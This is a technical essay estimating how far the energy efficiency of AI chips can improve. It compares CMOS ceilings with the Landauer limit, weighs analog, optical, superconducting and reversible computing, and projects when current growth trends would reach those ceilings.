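Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates the top speed of a GPU, not its efficiency. Across 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the growth in speed. The paper extends both trends until each reaches a limit. It assumes that transistors stop shrinking at a size drawn from a distribution with a hard minimum of 0.7 nanometres, slightly more than the width of silicon's repeating crystal unit. It also assumes that the number of cores stops growing when the transistors per core fall to about the lowest count in past designs, which was 600,000 across all the GPUs and about 2.4 million for those used in machine learning.

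The model predicts that speed will level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10^14 to 10^15 FP32 operations per second. NVIDIA rates the Rubin at 1.3 × 10^14, already within that range. But the forecast excludes matrix units, which do nearly all the arithmetic in AI. In FP4, the Rubin's matrix units are about 270 times faster than its ordinary FP32 units.

Epoch AI's model does not explicitly include heat or energy, so its result does not directly measure FLOP/J. A chip could reach 10^15 operations per second by drawing more power, with no gain in efficiency. The model also leaves out stacked chips and assumes that cores cannot become simpler than past designs. The forecast is useful for judging the performance limits of general-purpose GPU cores, but it is weak evidence about the efficiency of AI chips.

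### The estimates in common units

The table uses rough conversions to make these estimates comparable. For Frank and Edwards and for the roadmap, it multiplies the Rubin's current efficiency by the predicted improvement in transistors. This assumes that the improvement starts from the Rubin's process and that nothing else about the chip changes. The Epoch AI figure assumes a chip that draws 1,800 watts and has the same ratio of FP4 to FP32 speed as the Rubin. The Sandia figure is for the lowest-energy 8-bit multiply-add, counted as two operations, with its efficiency doubled for FP4.

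The low estimates mostly describe what the industry will get if it keeps building chips much as it does now. The estimate from Ho and colleagues is closer to a physical ceiling, but it is probably too high, given noise, leakage and memory. A central value near 10^15 FP4/J, about 50 times the Rubin chip, seems easier to defend. That is only about one standard deviation below their estimate, and reaching it would still require transistors and wires far better than any on the roadmap.

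| Estimate | What it assumes | FP4/J | Relative to a Rubin chip at 1,800 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | Arithmetic unit with switches near the thermal limit | 4.7 × 10^15 | 240× |
| Ho and colleagues, one standard deviation either way | The same | 0.9–24 × 10^15 | 50–1,200× |
| Midpoint case, corrected for noise | 550 kT for each transistor and its wire | 1.5 × 10^15 | 75× |
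| Midpoint case, wires as planned for 2037 | Near-ideal transistors, ordinary wires, 0.6 volts | 2.4 × 10^14 | 12× |
| Frank and Edwards | Planned transistors, with or without lower voltage | 0.4–2.3 × 10^14 | 2–12× |
| Epoch AI | Smallest transistors and leanest cores | 0.15–1.5 × 10^14 | 0.8–8× |
| Mamaluy and colleagues | Leanest digital multiply-add, logic only | 4 × 10^13 | 2× |
| Industry roadmap to 2037 | Planned transistors at planned voltages | 4 × 10^13 | 2× |
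| *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* | 100 fJ per operation, format not given | 1 × 10^13 | 0.5× |

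## The gap between the ceiling and the Landauer limit

The Landauer limit would allow computing to be tens of thousands of times more energy-efficient than the ceiling for CMOS chips. Most of this difference comes from the way standard logic handles signals, and several kinds of hardware could reduce it. So far, the measured savings are small or come from single components.

### From erased bits to operations

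Erasing a bit at 300 kelvin releases at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) uses the same figure as a benchmark for learning systems, far above what any hardware achieves. Converting bits erased per joule to FLOP/J requires knowing how many bits each operation erases.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, assumes 10 bit erasures per FP8 operation. Each operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, which erases about 8 bits, and the rest allow for intermediate steps. This puts the Landauer limit at about 3 × 10^19 FP8/J, which is 6.6 orders of magnitude above the Vera Rubin site's 7 × 10^12 and 4.4 above the CMOS ceiling of 1.2 × 10^15 in FP8.

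Ordinary circuits erase more than this because they lose information at every gate. An AND gate with random inputs takes in two bits, but its output is 1 only a quarter of the time, so it carries 0.81 bits of information. The gate loses the other 1.19 bits, which dissipates at least 0.82 kT, the figure DeBenedictis and colleagues give. A full adder with random inputs loses the same amount. The 8-bit version of the minimal multiplier has 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders, so it erases about 140 bits if each of these has random inputs.

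The number of bits erased per operation can also be far lower. If the chip keeps the two numbers it multiplied, adding their product to a running total erases nothing apart from rounding, because subtracting the product restores the old total. Forethought's reasoning can therefore apply to a whole matrix multiplication instead of a single operation. Two matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers go in and one comes out, so the chip loses 1.3 × 10^8 bits over 1.4 × 10^11 operations, or about a thousandth of a bit per operation. Only a chip that computed reversibly at every intermediate step could erase so few bits.

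| What the count covers | Bits erased per FP8 operation | Landauer limit (FP8/J) | Multiple of the CMOS ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix multiplication, reversible inside | 0.001 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 300 million |
| One 8-bit number per operation | 8 | 4.4 × 10^19 | 37,000 |
| Forethought's assumption, before rounding | 10 | 3.5 × 10^19 | 30,000 |
| Every gate in a minimal 8-bit multiplier | 140 | 2.5 × 10^18 | 2,100 |
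| Every switch in the midpoint CMOS case | 1,200 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 250 |

The minimum heat depends on the data as well as the circuit. DeBenedictis and colleagues analyse an artificial synapse that stores one bit and changes it only when new data contradict it. If 1% of steps carry data for that synapse, and 1% of those data are new, the minimum heat is about 0.0006 kT per step, over a thousand times less than for the AND gate.

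Forethought's figure of 10 is sensible for a chip that treats each operation as a separate, irreversible step. But the limit is a weak guide to what engineers can build because it changes by six orders of magnitude depending on how it is calculated, and the reasons for the gap are more informative than its size.

### What makes up the gap

The midpoint case of the model by Ho and colleagues gives a rough breakdown of the gap. Each switch uses 0.17 attojoules, 60 times the Landauer limit. If an FP4 operation takes 300 switches and the number grows with the square of the number of bits, an FP8 operation takes 1,200, or 120 for each of Forethought's 10 erasures. Charging the wires doubles the energy. Averaging over uncertain parameters made the published ceiling half the midpoint value, which adds another factor of 2. Multiplying 60 by 120 and by the two factors of 2 gives about 29,000, which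 accounts for the gap.

The factor of 120 is 12 times 10. A minimal FP8 multiplier would need about 120 switches, or 12 per erasure, and the midpoint case allows ten times as many to account for control circuits and transistors that switch more often.

| Source of the gap | Factor | Does physics require it? | Designs that attack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for a reliable switch | 60 | The energy barrier, yes; losing its energy as heat, no | Reversible logic, error-tolerant logic |
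| Switches in a minimal multiplier | 12 | No, it comes from building arithmetic out of logic gates | Analog and optical computing |
| Overhead and activity | 10 | No | Fixed-weight and other specialised chips |
| Charging wires | 2 | Signals must travel, but need not lose their energy | In-memory and optical computing, reversible logic |
| Averaging uncertain parameters | 2 | No, it is a property of the estimate | None |

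The first factor is probably too small. A chip that keeps errors rare needs about 550 kT for each transistor and its wire, which is 790 times the Landauer limit. With that value, the midpoint case is about 95,000 times below Forethought's limit. The gap is about 140,000 times if the true ceiling is near 10^15 FP4/J, which seemed the easiest value to defend.

Even the reliability factor is only partly a physical limit. Thermal noise sets a minimum for the energy in a signal, but Frank and Edwards point out that a circuit doesn't have to turn that energy into heat. Ordinary CMOS does so because it connects each node abruptly to the supply or to ground.

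### Computing with unreliable switches

Mamaluy and colleagues point out that neural networks could run below the usual floor of 100 kT per switch because they tolerate some errors. The savings are modest, however. At 60 times the Landauer limit, a switch uses 42 kT, already well below that floor. If all 42 kT acted as a barrier and a network could accept one wrong operation in a thousand, each of the 1,200 switches in an operation could fail about once in 1.2 million times, which requires a barrier of 14 kT. This would reduce the energy by a factor of 3, while the gap is a factor of 30,000. At 7 kT, about two thirds of operations would contain an error.

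Correcting the errors can easily use up the saving. Performing each operation three times and taking a majority vote more than triples the energy. Checking a matrix multiplication takes less energy, because an extra row holding the sum of each column reveals most errors with little extra arithmetic. But the chip has to repeat the part that failed, and errors would be frequent. A sum of 4,096 products takes about 8,000 multiplications and additions, so at one error in a thousand operations it would contain about eight errors. Some errors also do far more damage than others, because flipping a bit in a number's exponent can change the number by a large factor, while flipping its last bit barely changes it.

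### Analog and in-memory computing

An analog circuit can multiply without logic gates. In one common design, a grid of wires has an adjustable resistor at every crossing, and each resistor's conductance represents a weight. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows. The current through each resistor is its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in each column add up on that column's wire. The grid therefore performs a whole matrix multiplication at once, where the weights are stored. This is a way to reduce the factor of 120, and it also removes the energy of fetching weights from memory.

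Mamaluy and colleagues favour an analog cell made of two transistors and a capacitor, which replaces thousands of switches with a handful of charge transfers. They put its energy use within their target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation, counting only the device itself. If an operation here means a multiply-add, the range is 2 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 operations per joule. The top of that range is less than twice the CMOS ceiling for FP8, so this kind of analog computing would barely enter the gap. But it might get near the ceiling without requiring transistors 180 times more efficient than today's.

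Noise makes analog circuits use more energy as their precision increases. The random voltage on a capacitor is √(kT/C), and neighbouring levels have to be several times that far apart for a circuit to distinguish them. With a spacing of six times the noise, storing one of 16 levels takes a CV² of about 9,200 kT, or 38 attojoules. Storing one of 256 levels takes 2.4 million kT, or 10 femtojoules. Each extra bit quadruples the energy, whereas a digital circuit only needs one more node. Eight digital nodes at 550 kT each take 4,400 kT, less than a five-hundredth of the energy of the 8-bit analog value.

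Grids reduce this problem by adding up many products before measuring the result. But noise builds up when one analog step feeds another, so a chip usually has to convert its results back to digital form before the next layer. Suppose a converter uses 1 picojoule for an 8-bit reading, 100 times the noise minimum. With 256 weights in each column, one reading covers 512 operations, so conversion adds 2 femtojoules to each. That is a fiftieth of what a Rubin chip uses per FP8 operation, but more than twice the 0.85 femtojoules at the CMOS ceiling. Longer columns spread each reading over more operations, but their sums cover a wider range and need more precise readings.

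Existing grids are also small. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest programmable ones hold about a million weights and that no chip holds more than 100 million. A model with 70 billion weights would need at least 700 such chips, and the links between them would carry data that a GPU keeps in one package. The resistors are hard to set accurately and wear out when rewritten. In cells that store weights as charge, the charge leaks away. Mamaluy and colleagues add that the transistors in these cells must respond in proportion to the signal despite differences between devices, which digital transistors do not need to do.

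### Weights fixed in hardware

A chip built for a single model can store the weights permanently beside the circuits that use them. The start-up Taalas has done this with its HC1 chip, which contains the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Wright and colleagues cite reports that HC1 produces about 10,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times faster than GPUs running the same model, and uses about a tenth of the power. If both ratios applied to the same work, the energy per token would fall about 100-fold. But GPUs become much more efficient when they serve many users together, so the comparison depends on how many users the GPUs were serving.

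Most of the benefit comes from not having to read the weights. When an H100 chip serves the 70-billion-weight model to one user, reading the weights takes 13.1 joules per token, compared with 0.07 for arithmetic and 0.25 for the stored intermediate results of an 8,000-token conversation. Eliminating those reads makes the chip about 40 times as efficient. With 180 users, reading the weights takes only 0.07 joules per token, so eliminating the reads saves 18% of the energy.

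Fixed weights cannot remove the remaining memory traffic, because the intermediate results change with every conversation. Attention also multiplies these results by one another, so neither number is known in advance. Wright and colleagues make the same point about Taalas's approach.

Knowing the weights in advance also simplifies the arithmetic. Every nonzero FP4 value is a power of two or three times a power of two. Multiplying an integer by a power of two only shifts its digits, which fixed wiring can do without gates, and multiplying by three takes one addition. A fixed FP4 weight therefore needs at most one adder in place of a multiplier, although the circuit still has to add up the products. Liu and colleagues, whose proposal Wright and colleagues describe, would encode the weights in the routes of the metal wires and predict a 1,000-fold gain in energy efficiency over GPUs. A gain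 that large seems plausible only against a GPU that uses nearly all its energy on memory or while idle.

These savings mostly bring a complete chip closer to the CMOS ceiling, which excludes memory, and do much less to raise the ceiling. The chip also becomes outdated when a better model appears, and Wright and colleagues expect manufacturers to release new versions about once a year.

### Optical computing

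Light can pass through a material, spread out and recombine without charging any wires. A suitably shaped material can therefore multiply a set of inputs by a fixed matrix, using almost all the energy to produce and measure the light. Wright and colleagues propose a block of glass in which tiny variations in structure represent the weights. Each weight would take up about one cubic wavelength, so at a wavelength of one micrometre, about a trillion weights would fit in a cubic centimetre. The proposal rests on rough calculations, and nobody has built such a device at that scale.

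Photons arrive at random, which limits how precisely a detector can measure light. A photon of that wavelength carries 2 × 10^-19 joules, or about 48 kT. A detector has to count about 65,000 photons to measure brightness to one part in 256, which takes 13 femtojoules. If the matrix has 1,000 rows and columns, each measurement covers 2,000 operations, so the light uses 6.5 attojoules per operation. That is about 1.5 × 10^17 operations per joule, 130 times the CMOS ceiling in FP8.

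Conversion would use far more energy than the light. The same matrix has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and converting them at 1 picojoule each would take 1 femtojoule per operation. This would lower the efficiency to 10^15 operations per joule, slightly below the CMOS ceiling. A matrix with ten times as many inputs and outputs would use a tenth of the conversion energy per operation and could exceed the ceiling about eightfold.

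Wright and colleagues want to avoid most conversions by running many layers of the network inside the glass. But a neural network also needs steps in which the output is not proportional to the input, and ordinary glass responds that way only to intense light, which takes more energy per pulse and so reduces the advantage. The block would also have to reproduce the trained weights accurately, because nobody could adjust them afterwards. The proposal allows for programmable electronics around the glass to correct for flaws, but these would use some of the energy saved.

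### Superconducting circuits

A superconductor carries current without resistance, so moving a signal through it can release very little heat. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, measured the energy needed to move a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current, between two neighbouring positions in a strip of niobium. The two positions can represent 0 and 1. An alternating current pushed the vortex back and forth at 4.2 kelvin, while a magnetic probe recorded how far its motion lagged behind the force. The lag gives the work done in each cycle. The lowest value was 1.6 × 10^-22 joules, four times the Landauer limit at that temperature.

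Unlike steady back-and-forth driving, erasing a bit has to leave the vortex in a chosen position wherever it started. Fridman and colleagues estimated from simulations that the energy of erasure is within a factor of ten of the Landauer limit.

The vortices that took the least energy to move were also the least reliable. In two of the four pairs of positions, including the one with the lowest measured work, the barrier was so low that heat alone moved the vortex at a detectable rate, so a memory bit like that would soon lose its value. In a pair with a higher barrier, an undisturbed vortex would jump about once in 12 days, and in another it would practically never jump, but moving these vortices took more work. The reliability factor in the CMOS gap therefore applies here too. Faster switching also took more work. In the pair with the lowest work, the work per cycle rose about tenfold between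 300 hertz and 100 kilohertz, and even the faster rate is about 18,000 times slower than an H100's clock.

Refrigeration removes much of the remaining advantage. Even with a perfect refrigerator, each joule released at 4.2 kelvin takes 71 joules in total. Because the Landauer limit is 71 times lower at that temperature than at 300 kelvin, the vortex's total becomes four times the room-temperature limit, or 1.1 × 10^-20 joules. That is still one-fifteenth of the switch's energy in the midpoint CMOS case. Amir (2026) notes in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that the refrigerator considerably shrinks the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over present chips. A perfect refrigerator would reduce that advantage to about 14,000-fold, and a real one would reduce it further. The experiment also leaves out the circuits that a working memory needs to select, write and read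 each bit.

### How reversible CMOS recovers energy

Reversible CMOS keeps the signal energy high enough to resist noise but returns most of it to the power supply. Ordinary CMOS loses ½CV² whenever it charges a node of capacitance C to the supply voltage V, because the full voltage suddenly appears across a transistor. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time T, the node's voltage keeps up with it, so the voltage across the transistor stays small. The current I is then CV/T, and a transistor of resistance R releases I²RT of heat. This equals (RC/T)CV², or 2RC/T times the ordinary loss. For an RC of 2 picoseconds and a rise of 200 picoseconds, the loss is 2% of the ordinary loss.

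If the supply voltage then falls just as gradually, the charge flows back out of the node. A circuit called a power clock supplies the rising and falling voltage, usually by letting energy oscillate between a capacitor and an inductor. This slow charging and recovery is called adiabatic switching.

Two rules keep the losses low. A transistor must not turn on while there is a voltage across it, and it must not turn off while current flows through it. Breaking either rule wastes energy, and slowing the clock does not reduce that waste. Following both rules throughout a circuit also requires reversible logic, because the circuit can discharge a node gradually only if it still holds information that determines whether the node is a 0 or a 1.

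Many practical designs break the rules slightly. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, simulated a design in which charge returns to the supply through a transistor that stops conducting when the voltage falls below its threshold, leaving some energy behind. With a threshold of 0.3 volts and a supply of 0.7 volts, that energy is 9% of what ordinary CMOS uses in a full cycle, so the design can be at most about 11 times as efficient. They also found that the circuit starts to charge both of a gate's outputs before draining the wrong one to ground, a loss they had not seen in earlier work.

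### Results from reversible chips

The London company Vaire Computing has built a test chip, Ice River, that combines reversible logic with an on-chip power clock. In a test in August 2025, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 megahertz in a 22-nanometre process. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2. These factors appear to be the energy of an ordinary circuit divided by that of Ice River, since 1.41 would then mean 29% less energy, in line with the Science News figure.

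Ice River was mainly a test of the power clock. Vaire's Hannah Earley said the company kept the logic simple and did not optimise it, according to eeNews Europe's *vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*. Vaire is focusing more on the logic in its second chip, which it wants to compete with ordinary chips on power, speed and area.

The gains predicted from simulations and theory are larger. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) analyses a circuit that recycles 29/30 of its energy in every clock cycle. Hanninen, Snider and Lent (2014) predicted a tenfold gain for 32-nanometre transistors and up to a 10,000-fold gain for future ones with very low leakage. For the transistors planned for 2037, Frank and Edwards calculated a 405-fold gain over ordinary logic at the same 0.245 volts.

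| Design | Evidence | Conditions | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice River, adder | Measured | 22 nm, 500 MHz | 1.4× |
| Ice River, capacitor array | Measured | 22 nm, 500 MHz | 1.8× |
| Łukowski and colleagues, 4-bit comparator | Simulated | 16 nm, 500 MHz | 2.1× |
| Łukowski and colleagues, 2-bit multiplier | Simulated | 16 nm, 100 MHz | 4.9× |
| *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* | Circuit analysis | Losses in logic and drive resistors | 30× |
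| Frank and Edwards | Device model | 2037 transistors, 0.01 watts per die | 405× |
| Hanninen and colleagues | Prediction | 32 nm; future low-leakage transistors | 10×; up to 10,000× |

### Losses in a complete reversible chip

Łukowski and colleagues compared their circuits with ordinary CMOS that switches in every clock cycle. In their adiabatic design, each gate produces both its result and the opposite value, so one of its two outputs charges every cycle. Nodes in a busy ordinary multiplier charge in only about 19 to 25% of cycles. Correcting for this removes the multiplier's 4.9-fold saving, leaving the two designs about equal in energy use. At the 10% activity typical of whole chips, the adiabatic version would use twice as much energy as the ordinary one.

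The power clock uses energy too. The one designed by Łukowski and colleagues draws 1.34 milliwatts at 0.9 volts and 3 gigahertz before it drives any logic. It can supply about 256 gates on each of its four outputs without much distortion, so the clock itself uses 0.44 femtojoules per gate in every cycle. An ordinary logic node in the industry's 2022 roadmap uses 0.49 femtojoules, and only when it switches. Driving more gates would reduce the clock's own energy use per gate, but heavier loads distorted the timing.

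Much of that loss comes from the inductor. An oscillator with a quality factor of Q loses 2π/Q of its stored energy in each cycle. The inductors in this design have a Q of 20, a loss of 31%, and they have to sit outside the chip. Frank and Edwards report a Q of about 3,000 for a Sandia resonator, a loss of 0.2%, but only in a simulation with a simple load. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing adiabatic circuits, counts only the charge that the logic takes from the clock, although an inefficient clock could lose all the energy that such a circuit saves.

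Slow operation is the other main drawback. Halving the clock speed halves the energy per operation and cuts the power to a quarter, so two slow chips can do the work of one for half the electricity. Earley made this argument to FirstPrinciples. But the second chip would cost far more than the electricity it saved, as is also true of running ordinary chips at a lower voltage. Any adiabatic circuit looks more efficient when it runs more slowly, so a claimed saving means little unless the speed is also given.

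The largest figure from Frank and Edwards depends on the same trade-off. Their best adiabatic node releases about 0.1 attojoules per switch, compared with 240 for an ordinary node at the standard voltage planned for 2037. The adiabatic figure assumes that each die uses only 0.01 watts. Such a die would perform about 10^17 switches a second, which an ordinary 2037 die could do on 24 watts. Matching an ordinary die that uses 1,000 watts would therefore take about 40 adiabatic ones. They would be cool enough to stack closely, but the cost of the extra dies would remain. The estimate also leaves out current leaking through the gates and the additional circuits that reversible designs need.

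Some of those circuits exist to avoid erasing information. A reversible processor has to keep its intermediate results until it can undo the steps that produced them, so it needs more memory and often performs many operations twice. Writing the results into blank memory only postpones the energy use, because the chip has to erase the memory once it fills up. Takahashi and Hayashi argue that an energy estimate should therefore include the energy used to prepare blank memory.

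For the designs closest to production, the Landauer limit matters much less than these overheads. The best node in Frank and Edwards's model still releases 34 times the Landauer limit per switch, and leakage is the main obstacle to going lower. Reversible logic is exempt from the limit, but that would make a practical difference only after it overcame this leakage.

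## How fast the headroom is being used up

In any one number format, the energy efficiency of AI hardware has doubled about every two to three years. A 200-fold improvement is 7.6 doublings, so at that pace chips would reach the CMOS ceiling in roughly 15 to 23 years. It will probably take longer, because recent gains have relied heavily on changes that designers can make only once.

### Koomey's law

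The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found that the number of computations a computer performs per kilowatt-hour at full load doubled every 1.6 years from the mid-1940s to about 2000, a pattern now known as Koomey's law, and then every 2.6 years (Koomey, 2017, *Our analysis of the electricity intensity of networks was published last month*). The first rate gives a 76-fold gain per decade, and the second a 14-fold gain. Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of the voltage reductions that came with Dennard scaling.

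The energy efficiency of desktop computers doubled every 1.5 years after 1975, according to Koomey's *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis*. In 1985, the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that the energy per computation could fall by a factor of 10^11, and Koomey put the reduction since then at less than a factor of 10^5. Feynman's estimate was of what physics allows in theory, so CMOS probably can't achieve most of the remaining reduction.

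Newer data also point to a slowdown. In November 2026, MIT released a public database of processors that it built with Koomey (Koomey, *MIT processor database just released*, 2026). The first graph from it, in Koomey's *What's next for computing?* (2026), shows that transistor counts on general-purpose processors have fallen behind the old pace of doubling every two years. The graph doesn't measure efficiency, but having fewer new transistors makes it harder to add specialised circuits.

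### Rates for AI hardware

AI chips have improved at about the same rate as other computers since 2000, or somewhat faster.

| Hardware | Growth in efficiency per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, mid-1940s to 2000 | 54% | 1.6 |
| Computers after 2000 | 31% | 2.6 |
| AI chips, 2010–2023, FP32 without matrix units | 26% | 3.0 |
| Leading AI chips up to 2024 | 40% | 2.1 |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025, FP16 | 34% | 2.4 |
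| Fastest NVIDIA data centre GPUs, 2007–2025, FP32 then FP16 | 55% | 1.6 |

The third and fourth rows come from Epoch AI's 2023 survey of AI hardware and its 2024 update. The fifth comes from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* divides peak FP16 speed by the power of the whole site for the ten fastest AI supercomputers at each point in time, and gives a 90% confidence interval of 25 to 43% a year for the improvement. Nearly all the improvement came from better chips. The most efficient scientific supercomputers, which use 64-bit numbers, improved by a similar 31% a year between 2013 and 2023.

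Part of the much faster growth in the last row comes from a change of number format. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses FP32 speeds for chips made before 2016, which had no FP16 circuits. If halving the number of bits accounts for a factor of 2 to 4, the remaining growth is about 44 to 50% a year. That still includes another one-time gain, from the introduction of matrix units in 2017. The supercomputer figure is the best guide to steady progress because the leading chip at the start of its period, NVIDIA's V100, already had FP16 matrix units.

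Comparing chips across different number formats gives even higher growth rates. NVIDIA's chart of "Huang's law" shows a 1,000-fold gain in speed between 2016 and 2024, but it compares FP16 on the older chip with sparse FP4 on the newer one. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this implies growth of 138% a year, and argue that the trend can't be used to predict future progress because number formats can't keep getting shorter.

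### What the newest chips add

The Rubin extends these trends to 2026, but the growth rate depends heavily on the number format. The table compares the Rubin with the H100 of 2022, which runs FP8 at twice its FP16 speed. The ranges come from the Rubin's two power figures, 1,800 and 2,300 watts.

| Format | H100 (10^12 operations/J) | Rubin (10^12 operations/J) | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
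|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1.4 | 1.7–2.2 | 5–12% | 6–13 |
| FP8 | 2.8 | 7.6–9.7 | 28–36% | 2.3–2.8 |
| Shortest available (FP8, then FP4) | 2.8 | 15–19 | 52–62% | 1.4–1.6 |

FP16 efficiency has hardly changed since 2024. Epoch AI's 2024 update put Meta's MTIA chip at up to 2.1 × 10^12 FP16/J, about the same as the Rubin. NVIDIA's 2025 Blackwell Ultra achieves about 2.0 × 10^12, based on the power and FP8 speed that Del Sozzo and colleagues list.

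FP8 kept up with the longer trend, partly because NVIDIA gave FP16 a smaller share of the chip. It had already done the same to FP64, whose peak speed has fallen since the H100. Moving circuits from one format to another improves the favoured format's figures without making transistors or wires more efficient, and the gains stop once the short formats have all the space they can use. The true rate of improvement at a fixed format therefore probably lies between the FP16 and FP8 figures.

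### When the headroom would run out

If efficiency grows at a constant rate, the time left is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the headroom. For 200-fold headroom, that is 15 years with a two-year doubling time and 23 years with a three-year one. The table shows when efficiency would reach other ceilings, starting from a Rubin chip at 1,800 watts in 2026. The last column uses a six-year doubling time, close to the faster of the two FP16 rates above.

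| Headroom in FP4 | Basis | 2-year doubling | 3-year doubling | 6-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12× | Near-ideal transistors with the wires planned for 2037 | 2033 | 2037 | 2048 |
| 50× | Ceiling of about 10^15 FP4/J | 2037 | 2043 | 2060 |
| 240× | Central estimate by Ho and colleagues | 2042 | 2050 | 2073 |
| 1,200× | One standard deviation higher | 2046 | 2057 | 2087 |

Because growth is exponential, even large errors in the estimated ceiling change the date we reach it by only a few years. One standard deviation in the estimate by Ho and colleagues is a factor of 5, or 2.3 doublings. That many doublings take about five years at the fastest rate in the table and seven at the middle one. The growth rate matters more. For a ceiling 240 times above the Rubin, going from a two-year to a six-year doubling time delays the date by more than 30 years.

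### Why progress should slow before the end

Efficiency is unlikely to keep growing at a constant rate because the easiest sources of improvement run out first. Shorter numbers and integer arithmetic may improve efficiency by another factor of about 2, and simpler circuits by a factor of 3. In the midpoint case of the model by Ho and colleagues, the remaining 150-fold gain has to come from using less energy per switch, which depends on manufacturing.

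Manufacturing has improved much more slowly than AI chips as a whole. TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's chips, began production on its N2 process in late 2025 and plans to introduce its A14 process in 2028. In April 2025 it said A14 would use up to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed. That would make the same circuit up to 1.43 times as efficient after about three years, or 13% a year. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about 15 generations, or 45 years. In Dally's breakdown of NVIDIA's progress, manufacturing contributed a factor of 3 over 12 years, or about 10% a year. The industry's 2022 roadmap is slower still, with a doubling in 15 years.

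Wires account for almost half of the energy per switch, so even a transistor that used no energy would make each switch only 2.3 times as efficient. Lowering the voltage would save energy in both the transistors and the wires, but noise and leakage limit how low it can go.

Even a mild slowdown adds many years. If the next doubling takes two years and each one after that takes 20% longer than the last, a 200-fold improvement takes about 30 years, compared with 15 if every doubling took two years. The final doubling would take about seven years.

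### Government and industry targets

Several organisations are aiming for much faster gains than the manufacturing trend. According to Mamaluy and colleagues, a US Energy Department roadmap aims for a 100-fold improvement in the energy efficiency of microelectronics within ten years and 1,000-fold within twenty. AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in AI chips, estimates that its AI systems had become four times as efficient by mid-2026, and it aims for 20 times by 2030. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a vision paper by researchers from universities and companies including NVIDIA, Google and OpenAI, sets the most ambitious target, a 1,000-fold improvement within ten years.

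| Plan or target | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Industry roadmap, 2022–2037 | 5% | 15 |
| TSMC, N2 to A14 | 13% | 5.8 |
| AMD, from mid-2026 to 2030 | 43–50% | 1.7–1.9 |
| Energy Department, first ten years | 58% | 1.5 |
| Energy Department, second ten years | 26% | 3.0 |
| *AI+HW 2035* | 100% | 1.0 |

If the Energy Department's targets applied to the Rubin's peak FP4 efficiency, the ten-year target would require 1.9 × 10^15 FP4/J. That is below Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the ceiling for ordinary CMOS, but about twice the ceiling of 10^15 that seems easier to defend. The twenty-year target would require 1.9 × 10^16, which is four times their central estimate but within one standard deviation. Ordinary CMOS could therefore meet the ten-year target only if the ceiling is fairly high, and the twenty-year target only if it is near the top of the estimated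 range.

The targets are easier to meet if they start from a less efficient baseline or include more than the chip. Mamaluy and colleagues start from systems that use at least 10 picojoules per operation. A 100-fold improvement on 10 picojoules is 100 femtojoules, and a Rubin site already uses less than that per operation at its rated FP4 speed. Real workloads can also become more efficient without better chips, because they often run far below the rated speed.

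*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) splits efficiency into four factors that multiply together: silicon, number formats, model architecture, and the software and systems that run the model. The CMOS ceiling limits only the gains from silicon and some of those from number formats. A model that needs fewer operations to give an equally good answer uses less energy at the same FLOP/J.

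The 1,000-fold target in *AI+HW 2035* includes these gains from better models and software. If hardware keeps improving by 34% a year, the rate for AI supercomputers, it will contribute a factor of about 19 in ten years, and models and software would have to provide the remaining factor of 53. Lu cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, a rate that would give a factor of 180 in ten years. The target could therefore be achievable with hardware still well below the CMOS ceiling, although progress on one image-recognition task may not carry over to all of AI.

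### Can AI speed up chip design?

AI systems can already design working processors, at least in simulation. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes a general-purpose processor for which the start-up's AI systems developed everything from the instruction set to the final layout. Across 25 test programs, it delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of an existing processor core. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that the tests took place before any chip was made. The advantage was 3.83 times on the 15 programs that the AI had not tuned the design for, which implies about six times on the other ten.

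Instruction handling takes only about 11% of a current GPU's energy, so an AI chip has less waste of this kind to remove. Still, AI could help engineers reduce data movement, test more layouts and finish designs sooner. NVIDIA uses AI agents in its chip engineering, according to Burt's *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (2026).

Whether AI could compress decades of progress into a few years depends mostly on manufacturing. Chen and colleagues note that AI changes over months and hardware over years, and they want to use AI in every stage of chip design to narrow the gap. Faster design would let companies use each new process sooner and build chips for current models instead of those of two or three years ago. But using most of the remaining headroom requires new transistors and wires, which better circuit design cannot provide.

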